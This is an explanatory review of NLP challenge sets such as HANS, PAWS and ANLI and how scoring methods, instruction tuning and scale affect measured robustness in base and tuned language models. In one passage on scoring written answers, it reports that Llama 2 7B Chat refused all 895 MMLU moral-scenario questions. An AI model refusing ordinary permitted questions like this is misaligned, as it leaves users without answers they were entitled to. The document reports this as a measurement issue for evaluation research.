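# Instruction tuning and model scale as sources of robustness on NLP challenge sets

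## What challenge sets test and how base and instruction-tuned models differ

A challenge set is a language test made up of items on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcut, or heuristic, is a surface rule that works on ordinary data, such as assuming that two sentences with many shared words mean the same thing. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began writing these sets in the late 2010s, when models were scoring well on the standard benchmarks but there was good reason to doubt that the scores reflected an understanding of sentence meaning.

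Language models have since gained more parameters and learned from far more text, and developers now train most of them further on tasks phrased as instructions. Either scale or instruction tuning might explain why a newer model passes a test that an older one failed. The models people use combine both, so separating their effects requires comparing versions of the same model and carefully accounting for what each version was trained on.

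### Inference, paraphrase and the shortcuts in their data

Most of the sets test natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks a label: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it cannot be, and neutral if it might be. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman et al., 2015) illustrates the labels with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."

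Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC" do, but "Flights from Florida to New York" describes a different trip, even though it uses the same words as the first. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) opens with this example.

SNLI, released by Bowman and colleagues, holds 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) applied much the same procedure to ten genres, from telephone calls to travel guides, to produce the 433,000 pairs of MNLI. For years these two corpora were the usual training data for NLI models.

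*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that workers who repeatedly had to write three sentences per caption fell into habits. They often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have primed them, since "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most indicative of entailment in SNLI and both ideas occur in the worked example above. A simple text classifier that never received the premise picked the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, whereas always guessing the most common label is right roughly 35% of the time.

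Word overlap is the shortcut that matters most for the sets below. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Of these, 2,158 are labelled entailment and only 261 are not. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can learn a separate rule for missing negations and still predict entailment from word overlap everywhere else. That leaves 128 counterexamples among nearly 393,000 training pairs, so minimising training error does almost nothing to discourage the overlap rule. The ordinary test set does not expose the rule either, because it comes from the same process and has the same gaps.

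McCoy and colleagues considered whether the models' architecture also contributed to the failures, and leaned towards the training data as a large part of the cause. If that is right, other data could in principle supply the missing signal, either as more pretraining text or as instructions.

### Building the tests

According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), adversarial inference sets appeared when scores on MNLI had begun to saturate. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), built by McCoy and colleagues, is the most tightly controlled of these sets and targets three heuristics.

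| Heuristic | The rule | A pair on which the rule wrongly predicts entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

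The heuristics are nested, each a special case of the one above it, so the builders kept items for a broader heuristic free of cases that fall under a narrower one. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails, then generated 1,000 items from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose a vocabulary in which every noun can plausibly do or undergo every action, so a model can't solve an item by noticing that an event is implausible, such as a book reading a student. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

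HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for its sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may have helped the judge too, although most readers would assume not. A three-label model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers therefore both count as non-entailment. Half the items are true entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, as does a model that never does. Accuracy on the non-entailment half, where the heuristic fails, is more informative than the overall score. It still has to be read alongside accuracy on the entailment half, because a model that always answers "non-entailment" would get every non-entailment item right without understanding the sentences.

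PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) tests whether models rely on word overlap to detect paraphrases, as HANS does for inference, but it uses sentences from real text. The standard paraphrase corpus, Quora Question Pairs, has only about 1,000 pairs in which both sentences contain the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so overlap is a good guide there. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program to generate the missing non-paraphrases. It tags each word in a sentence by its grammatical role, or as a person, place or organisation, then uses the tags to put the same words in a different order and keeps the version that a language model scores as most natural. This usually changes the meaning. To get paraphrases with equally high overlap, they translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the final set of 108,463 includes only pairs on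 which at least four agreed. Paraphrases make up 44% of the main Wikipedia portion but only 31% of the Quora portion, where always answering "no" would be right more than two thirds of the time.

ANLI (Adversarial NLI) is built around a model's errors instead of a rule. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, showed crowd workers a passage and a target label and asked them to write a hypothesis that the current model would misclassify. Workers could see the model's probabilities and try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When a hypothesis fooled the model, other people checked that the label was correct. For instance, one passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged ones. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model labelled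 it entailment.

There were three rounds, each against a stronger opponent:

- In round 1 the opponent was BERT-Large, a text-classifying network of 2018, trained on SNLI and MNLI. The passages came from Wikipedia.
- Round 2 used a group of models of a stronger type, RoBERTa, with the round 1 data and a fact-checking corpus added to their training. Drawing the opponent at random from the group kept writers from exploiting one model's quirks.
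- For round 3 the builders added the round 2 data to training and widened the passages to news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles.

ANLI's three test sets, of 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items, contain only verified items that fooled the model, including some by writers whose work is excluded from the training data. ANLI fits the definition of a challenge set only loosely, because nobody specified the shortcut in advance and the items were chosen for being hard for the classifiers of 2019. An improvement on ANLI is therefore much less specific than one on HANS, where it is clear which rule the model has stopped following.

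Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, deliberately kept models out of the writing process, on the grounds that a model in the loop bends the data towards its own failures. A contrast set comes from experts, ideally the people who made the original dataset, who take a test item and edit it slightly so that the correct answer usually changes. "Should uniforms be worn at school" becomes "Should uniforms be banned at school", and an argument that was against the claim is now for it. Whatever surface clues the item contained are mostly still there, while the label has moved. The accompanying measure is strict. For an original item *x* with contrast set *C(x)*, the model is consistent only if

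*ŷ(x′) = y′* for every pair *(x′, y′)* in *C(x)*,

where *ŷ* is the model's answer and *y′* the correct one. Coin-flipping on a set of four two-label items would succeed one time in sixteen. Gardner and colleagues made such sets for ten datasets and put the cost at around a person-week per thousand items.

They also state that every test in this family has only negative predictive power. A model that fails does not follow the intended rule, but a model that passes may not follow it either, because no test set covers all the nearby cases.

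*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. The tester draws up a grid with capabilities as rows, such as negation, word meaning, names and order of events, and three types of test as columns. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items that check one behaviour, such as recognising that "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" are different questions. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output, such as a typo or a different city name. In a directional test, the tester adds something with a known effect. For example, appending "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Templates turn each idea into hundreds of cases. These items are much easier than ANLI's, so failures on them are simpler to interpret.

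### From pretraining to an "instruct" model

These challenge sets first exposed failures in classifiers fine-tuned on SNLI, MNLI or Quora pairs. Language models today usually get the task in a prompt instead, so any shortcuts they use must come from elsewhere in their training.

That training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of web pages, books and code. Scale, as a rival explanation to instruction tuning, means the number of parameters and the amount of this pretraining. Pretraining produces a base checkpoint, which continues text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that a textbook may follow a question with a wrong answer and then explain the error, so a wrong answer can be a good continuation. They therefore consider it unclear whether a base model's output is an attempt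 at the right answer at all.

Instruction tuning still trains a model to predict the next token, but on different data. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, special markers show where each begins, and the loss is computed only on the response. Much of the research on robustness uses multitask instruction data such as FLAN and P3, which consist of many existing NLP datasets rewritten as instructions. Chat assistants learn from a broader mix of requests.

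Most released models then go through further training. Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, used in *Tulu 3* (2024), has the model answer problems such as mathematics questions and rewards only the answers that a check confirms are correct.

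"Instruct model" can therefore mean different things, even within one family. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an openly documented family from the Allen Institute for AI, are trained. The Think models go through supervised tuning on long reasoning traces, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The Instruct models start from the supervised Think checkpoint, so they have already been trained on reasoning traces. The RL-Zero models apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. If Olmo 3 Instruct beats its base model on HANS, instruction tuning is one of several possible causes.

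Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can tell at which training stage a behaviour appears. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses three sequences of checkpoints, from Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and OLMo 2 at 13 billion. Each sequence has a base, a supervised fine-tuned, a preference-tuned and a final version. Closed commercial models have no public base version for comparison.

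Base checkpoints may also have been trained on instruction data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) describes midtraining, a now common phase between pretraining and the later stages that mixes general text with specialised material, often including data in instruction format. Of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix, 5 billion come from FLAN and 1.1 billion from the Tülu 3 instruction data (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Comparing Olmo 3 Base with Olmo 3 Instruct therefore means comparing a model trained on some instruction data with one trained on more, which may understate the effect of such data.

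### Two claims and two kinds of robustness

One claim is that instruction data supplies robustness that scale does not. The argument is that a mixture of many datasets contains many different sets of writers' habits, so a surface rule that works in one dataset may fail in the next, and that the examples consistently show correct answers, whereas web text shows only likely ones. The opposing claim, though both could be true of the same model, is that tuning makes a model depend on format. The model learns to respond to particular phrasings and layouts, so it does well on tests that resemble them and loses its advantage on tests that do not.

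The natural way to test whether instruction tuning improves robustness is to compare a base and a tuned checkpoint of the same family and size on the same items, but this comparison is uneven. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) notes that tuning on one inference dataset is likely to help with others, whereas the base model gets at most a few solved examples in its prompt. A tuned model may therefore score higher because it is familiar with the task, not because it is generally resistant to shortcuts. Its lead can also depend on how the tester extracts an answer from each checkpoint.

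The two claims also concern different properties. A model has input robustness if it stays accurate on items that defeat a heuristic. To measure this, the tester changes the sentences under test and keeps the question fixed. Prompt robustness means that the model gives the same answers when the sentences stay fixed and the tester rewords or reformats the question without changing its meaning. CheckList's typos and swapped city names test input robustness because they alter the item. Asking "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" in one run and "Given the first sentence, must the second be true?" in another tests prompt robustness, and the variation in answers across such versions is the model's prompt sensitivity.

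A model can be robust to prompt wording without being robust on challenge sets, and vice versa. A model that answers "entailment" to everything is completely robust to prompt wording, but it fails every HANS item on which the heuristic fails. Another model might handle those items well under one wording and revert to counting shared words under another. A researcher who tested the second model with a single prompt would judge it robust or not depending on the wording.

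Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, split their study along these lines. In the first part they put solved examples from ordinary datasets in the prompt and compared performance on those datasets with performance on challenge counterparts, among them HANS, ANLI and PAWS. In the second they held 600 ANLI items constant and varied the setup around them, including the wording of the instruction, in 1,536 combinations. They measured consistency with Cohen's kappa,

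κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of items that get the same answer under two setups and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It does not refer to the correct labels at all, so a model can score high on it by being wrong in the same way every time.

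## How scoring can create or hide a difference between checkpoints

A language model produces probabilities for the next token, which a tester must convert into an answer such as "entailment" before scoring it. The several methods for doing this do not suit base and instruction-tuned checkpoints equally well, so the same matched pair can differ greatly in score under one method and very little under another.

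### From next-token probabilities to an answer

With option scoring, the tester gives the model a prompt containing a sentence pair, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" from HANS. The tester asks whether the first sentence entails the second, lists "A. yes" and "B. no", and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The tester then compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, without having the model generate any text, and counts the more probable letter as its answer. Every item gets a valid answer, even when both letters are very unlikely and the model would have written something else.

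Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating base models, also describe a cloze version, which drops the lettered list and scores the text of each answer as a continuation of the prompt. Longer answers tend to lose, because each extra token lowers the total probability. Testers correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters, or by comparing it with how likely the answer is without the question:

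score(*a*) = ln *P*(*a* | *q*) − ln *P*(*a* | *u*),

where *a* is the answer, *q* the question prompt and *u* the bare word "Answer:". This last correction also removes some of a model's general preference for one answer word over another, so it can change the label bias that a tester wants to measure. Gu and colleagues left it out for yes/no questions, arguing that a model should be able to produce such common words without help.

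HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, which complicates scoring for models that choose among three. Suppose a model gives entailment 40% and the other two labels 30% each. Entailment is the most probable label, yet non-entailment has 60% in total. Scoring by the most probable label or by the total is defensible, as long as the tester uses the same method for both checkpoints.

In free generation, the model writes a reply and the tester extracts the label using pattern matching, a trained classifier or a second language model. This extraction can be very inaccurate. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared extraction methods on written replies to survey questions. String matching identified the chosen option 55% of the time, while a classifier fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies identified it 99% of the time.

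The prompts usually differ too. A tuned model gets its request inside a chat template, the special markers that framed its tuning examples. A base model gets plain text, often with a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) follows this practice, giving the base model three examples and the tuned model none, because base models do not reliably follow bare instructions. This is sensible, but the two checkpoints then differ in template and examples as well as in weights. For one experiment, the study therefore gave the base model, the tuned model and several mixtures of their weights an identical plain prompt with three examples. The tuned model's average differed from its average with the chat template.

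Researchers who test only tuned models have less reason to worry about this. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of regional knowledge, uses chat templates and written answers for 19 tuned checkpoints, partly because several commercial models do not expose their probabilities. It acknowledges that the scores may reflect instruction-following as well as knowledge, but treats instruction-following as a minimal requirement for a modern model. Base checkpoints are not trained to follow instructions, so this reasoning does not apply to them.

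### Knowing the answer and knowing the format

A base model can score near chance on an inference set because the prompt does not make clear to it what kind of answer is expected. Madaan and colleagues used option scoring to test six base models of up to 405 billion parameters on five inference sets, including HANS and ANLI. Zero-shot accuracy, with no solved example in the prompt, was poor at every model size on four of the five sets. One example raised it sharply, and going beyond three or four added little. A single example can hardly teach a model what entailment is, so it more likely showed the model how the task and its labels work. The fifth set asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations, so it has no label scheme to infer. The models did reasonably well on it without examples, which fits this explanation.

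If a researcher compares both checkpoints zero-shot, then, the tuned one starts with an advantage that a single example might largely remove.

Models also learn the lettered format with scale. Gu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model throughout pretraining on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It scored at chance on the lettered version until it had seen about 400 billion tokens, while the cloze version was already informative. Among 15 finished base models, the weakest eight scored near chance on lettered questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but above chance on the cloze version. The strongest model, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% on the lettered version and 69.0% on the cloze version. *OLMES* therefore has testers score each model both ways and keep the better result.

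Which format works better also depends on the task. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) scored 22 models on eight multiple-choice sets. Average zero-shot accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, average accuracy was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze scoring. Adding up to ten solved examples to the prompt narrowed such gaps but often did not close them. The eight sets do not include a standard inference task, so it is unclear which format suits HANS, and a careful tester would try both.

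Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tried to separate what a model has learned from its skill at answering. They used 95 base and tuned models, from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, and 88,910 multiple-choice questions. In one condition the model answered the question in writing. In the other, the researchers turned every option into a plain statement and checked whether the correct statement had the lowest perplexity,

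PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)),

where *x*₁ to *x*_N are the statement's tokens. Low perplexity means that the model finds the text unsurprising. Written accuracy rose steeply with size, and it overtook statement ranking at much smaller sizes in tuned models than in base models. On statement ranking itself, base and tuned models followed roughly the same shallow curve. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly improves the step from a model's existing preferences to an explicit answer.

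That may be right, but statement ranking could miss a real improvement in understanding. Its scores levelled off well below the best written scores, and for most models the top two statements had almost equal perplexity. In a preliminary check on 51 models, which is more directly useful for challenge sets, ordinary option scoring with the question in the prompt behaved like written answering, so switching to option scoring does not remove format skill from the comparison.

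### Separating discrimination from label bias

A model that has not grasped the format may give nearly every item the same label. To detect this, let *H* be the share of entailment items that the model calls entailment, and *F* the share of non-entailment items that it also calls entailment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two labels:

balanced accuracy = (*H* + 1 − *F*)/2.

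A model that always answers "entailment" has *H* = 1 and *F* = 1. It gets every entailment item right and every other item wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Two further measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no judgements:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. These measures assume that each item produces some amount of evidence for entailment, and that the model answers "entailment" when the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of item. Label bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages, and is negative when the model leans towards "entailment" and positive when it leans away.

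Now hold discrimination at *d′* = 2 and move only the threshold:

| Label bias *c* | Correct on entailment items | Correct on non-entailment items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| +1 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 73.9% |

Suppose the first row is the base checkpoint and the second is the tuned one. Tuning has then raised accuracy on the non-entailment items by 34 points and balanced accuracy by 10, although the model separates entailment from non-entailment items no better than before. If the tuned checkpoint were in the third row instead, a researcher who reported only the non-entailment half of HANS would see an even larger improvement.

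Because *z* is infinite at 0 and 1, the tester has to adjust the counts slightly for a model that always gives one label, typically by adding half an item to each cell. With equal numbers of items per label, the constant "entailment" model then gets *d′* = 0 and a large negative *c*. The calculation assumes that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. Option scoring gives each item a difference in log-probability between the labels, so the tester can check this assumption by moving the cut-off along that difference and seeing how *H* and *F* change together. This check isn't possible with free generation, which gives only the final label.

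HANS alone also cannot show why a model has a negative *c*. All its items have high word overlap, so a model that follows the overlap heuristic gives the same answers as one that labels everything "entailment". Adding non-entailment pairs with few shared words distinguishes the two, because only the model that follows the heuristic rejects those pairs.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

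Option scoring made sense for base models, whose free continuations are often hard to interpret. Tuned models may open with "Sure" or a restatement of the question, and the answer letter with the highest first-token probability may not be the one they eventually give.

*My Answer is C* measures how often a model's first-token choice differs from its written answer, using six tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Wang, Ma and colleagues used MMLU and 414 survey questions on public issues, presented each question ten times with the options in a different order, and varied how firmly the instruction demanded a single letter. On the survey questions, the two choices differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B Chat, partly because the model often refused to answer. For the 70B version, the rate was as low as 13.3%. On MMLU, the 7B model's choices differed 51.4% of the time, and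 its accuracy was 41.0% when scored by the written answer but 34.9% when scored by the first token. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the choices differed on only 10.2% of questions, and the two accuracy scores were within half a point of each other.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found a larger gap in Gemma 7B Instruct, which scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by written answer. A base checkpoint scoring 40% would beat it by about ten points if Gemma were scored by first token, but lose by about eleven if it were scored by written answer. The gap arose partly because Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so its first token was not a letter. Reading the third token instead helped slightly, but the written answers remained more stable.

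The choice between scoring the first token and scoring the text also affects measured robustness. Wang, Hu and colleagues introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options, and computed the entropy of the resulting answers, which is 0 bits if the answer never changes and 2 bits if it is spread evenly over four options. When they reordered the options, Gemma's entropy was 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by text. For Mistral, whose first token usually matched its text, it was 0.52 either way. First-token scoring therefore makes Gemma look much less robust than Mistral, although their written answers were about equally stable.

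Scoring written answers can also distort results. Llama 2 7B Chat refused all 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios and so scored zero on them, whereas option scoring would have forced a choice each time. Solved examples can create label bias even as they teach the answer format. When the survey prompt in *My Answer is C* included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B Chat's first token favoured C about 85% of the time, against 32.1% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter.

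### Prompt sensitivity that comes from the grader

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring method. They ran seven tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For the multiple-choice sets, they compared option scoring with free generation marked by another language model, which received the question, the reference answer and the reply. They measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of accuracy across templates.

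With option scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% (chance with four options) to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Some templates asked for replies such as "I have chosen option" followed by the letter, so a model that complied would not begin with the letter. The ranking of the four open models was also more consistent across templates with the judge, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30. For the older Llama 2 7B Chat, the standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018, and mean accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

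A language-model judge is not always necessary. On a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based grader that recognises equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and the verdicts on individual answers varied more. Human markers assessed replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions received the same verdict under every template, compared with only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation among the same four open models on GPQA Diamond rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. All seven models were already tuned, so the experiment does not show whether tuning made them more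 stable than their base versions.

Scoring methods can disagree even when outputs are well formatted. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) found that fine-tuning increased prompt sensitivity under free generation but not under option scoring on a product-relevance task where 99.8% of written labels were valid.

### What a fair matched-pair comparison requires

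Retesting tuned models in their own format can show whether a shared prompt disadvantages them. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study of 41 open-weight models. In a typical story, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is away or while he is present. The researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two places after "David thinks the wine is in the". Base and tuned models first received identical plain text. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning had no significant effect.

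Plain text might have lowered the tuned models' scores, so Trott and colleagues retested all 21 of them in their own chat templates, with the task phrased as a question. They supplied the opening words of the reply, "David thinks the wine is in the", so the models couldn't write a preamble before the answer. Average accuracy was 62%, compared with 59.4% in the original format, though the best score of any tuned model still came from plain text. The shared prompt had lowered the tuned models' average accuracy, but only slightly compared with the effect of size. The drop could be larger on an inference task, where the answer is a label instead of the natural end of a sentence.

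*No Second Run* (2026) defines an evaluation protocol for base models by four choices: probability or generation, the number of solved examples, the required answer format, and the method of matching the answer to the key. A study of a matched pair should report all four for each checkpoint. For a difference in score to count as a difference in input robustness, the comparison should also meet these conditions:

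- Both checkpoints answer the same items in at least one identical prompt, and each also gets a run in the format that suits it. If the gap appears only in one of these runs, format is a likely cause.
- The base checkpoint gets solved examples, with the labels balanced, and the tuned one gets the same examples in the shared run.
- The tester reads the tuned model's written answers, or first confirms that they agree with its option scores, and reports refusals and unreadable replies separately from wrong answers.
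- Either both models may write out their reasoning before answering or neither may. Otherwise the gap includes the benefit of reasoning.
- Results include *H* and *F*, so that readers can calculate discrimination and label bias for themselves.
- Several wordings of the task go to both checkpoints, and the tester reports how many individual answers change as well as how far the average moves.

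## What larger models achieve without instruction tuning

To credit instruction tuning with a gain in robustness, researchers need to know how well base models perform on the same challenge sets as model size increases. In 2020, the largest base models did little better than chance on ANLI. By 2024, large base models scored well above chance on the common inference sets, but mostly when the prompt included a solved example, and they still missed at least 30% of items in ANLI's third round.

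### GPT-3 and its contemporaries on ANLI

OpenAI released GPT-3 as eight base models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced them, gives ANLI results for each. Every model up to 13 billion parameters scored almost exactly 33%, the score for guessing among three labels, even with solved examples in the prompt. The 175-billion-parameter model was clearly above chance only on round 3. It scored 34.5% there without examples and 40.2% with 50, according to the comparison figures in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced the FLAN instruction data. On round 2, it scored 34.0% with 50 examples.

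The round 3 development set is small, but OpenAI's researchers put the standard deviation of a score on it at 1.2 points, so 40.2% is well above chance. It is almost halfway between chance and the score of the best fine-tuned model of the time.

A model that can't do the ordinary version of a task will fail the adversarial version too, whatever rule it follows, so these scores aren't evidence that GPT-3 relied on shortcuts. On RTE, an ordinary inference set not designed to defeat a heuristic, only the largest version did convincingly better than chance. That version also scored 49.4%, no better than chance, when asked whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected a general weakness at comparing two pieces of text.

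Performance did not depend on parameter count alone. LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, scored between 39% and 40% on all three rounds without examples, better than the larger GPT-3. Giving it five examples slightly lowered its scores on rounds 1 and 2.

### Megatron-Turing NLG on HANS

Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, described in 2022, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Its developers used HANS to study how a base model learns from examples in its prompt, with the much smaller GPT-2 for comparison. They phrased each item as a question and used option scoring.

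| Test (chance level) | Model | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 2 (33.3%) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 35.4% | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| ANLI round 2 (33.3%) | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion | 36.6% | 39.7% | 39.6% |
| HANS (50%) | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 54.8% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| HANS (50%) | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion | 51.6% | 60.0% | 73.2% |

The 530-billion-parameter model scores slightly lower on HANS than a model less than 1/300 its size when tested without examples, but 23 points higher when tested with several.

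The developers traced much of the improvement to the first two examples. With no examples, the model assigned an average of 70% of its probability to the two allowed answers, "True" and "False". Two examples raised this to 100% and corrected a strong initial preference for one label. The model could make both changes, one to answer format and one to label bias, without having learned anything about syntax.

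The content of the examples also mattered. The developers normally chose examples from grammatical constructions in HANS other than the one being tested, and most checkpoints then did best with two examples and got worse with more. When the developers allowed examples to share the test item's construction, accuracy kept rising as they added examples. Examples that show only the format should not have this effect, so the model was apparently learning the patterns of particular constructions from its prompt, much as a classifier learns the patterns in its training set.

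The amount of pretraining also mattered. The developers ran the same test on checkpoints saved at several points in training. The final checkpoint benefited from additional examples even when they came from other constructions, but less trained checkpoints did not. GPT-2 never scored significantly above chance with any number of examples.

The model could separate the two kinds of item better than the 73.2% suggests. Its accuracy with two examples rose from 70.2% to 73% when both were entailments, because that made it less likely to answer "non-entailment". More examples combined with a shifted decision threshold raised accuracy to 78.6%. The shifted threshold corrects only label bias, so that part of the improvement reflects an ability the model already had. Without the correction, however, the developers found that the model still relied on word overlap and shared word sequences.

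### Six base models on five inference sets

The most direct evidence on model size comes from the same experiments in which Madaan and colleagues found that a single example helps so much. They tested six base models, which were Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B. The two Mixtral models are larger than Mistral 7B but use only part of their parameters for each token.

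The three Llama models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of training text cannot explain the differences in their performance. When the prompt included examples, the 405-billion-parameter model did best and the 8-billion-parameter model worst on HANS, ANLI, SNLI and MNLI. Adding more than about ten examples brought no further gains. On the remaining set, where the model must choose the better of two explanations, the 70-billion-parameter model scored about 85%, which is close to the maximum achievable.

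The best models reached 80 to 90% on some sets. ANLI round 3 remained the hardest set. The larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT on it, but none exceeded 70%.

Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the 405-billion-parameter model's mistakes on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's" and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best." MNLI labels the pair neutral, but the model answered entailment, as did 66 of the 100 people who labelled it for ChaosNLI, a collection of repeated human judgements on items from SNLI, MNLI and the explanation set.

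ChaosNLI's majority labels differ from the original labels on 32% of its MNLI items. Scored against the majority labels, the 405-billion-parameter model rises from 64.0% to 69.7% and the 70-billion-parameter model from 57.7% to 67.5%, while the 8-billion-parameter model gains only a point and a half. Scoring against the original labels therefore understates the benefit of size on these disputed items. ChaosNLI does not cover ANLI, so it is unknown how much of the 30% error on round 3 comes from disputed labels.

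### When the ability appears in pretraining

Madaan and colleagues also trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens each. They tested both during training with four examples in the prompt. The larger model began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and passed fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion. The smaller model never got above chance on HANS, SNLI or MNLI.

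The released Llama 3.1 8B did better on HANS than a model of the same size with much less training. Madaan and colleagues infer that a model of this size acquires the ability late in pretraining. A small model that performs at chance on HANS may therefore need more text, and it would be premature to conclude that 8 billion parameters are too few for the task.

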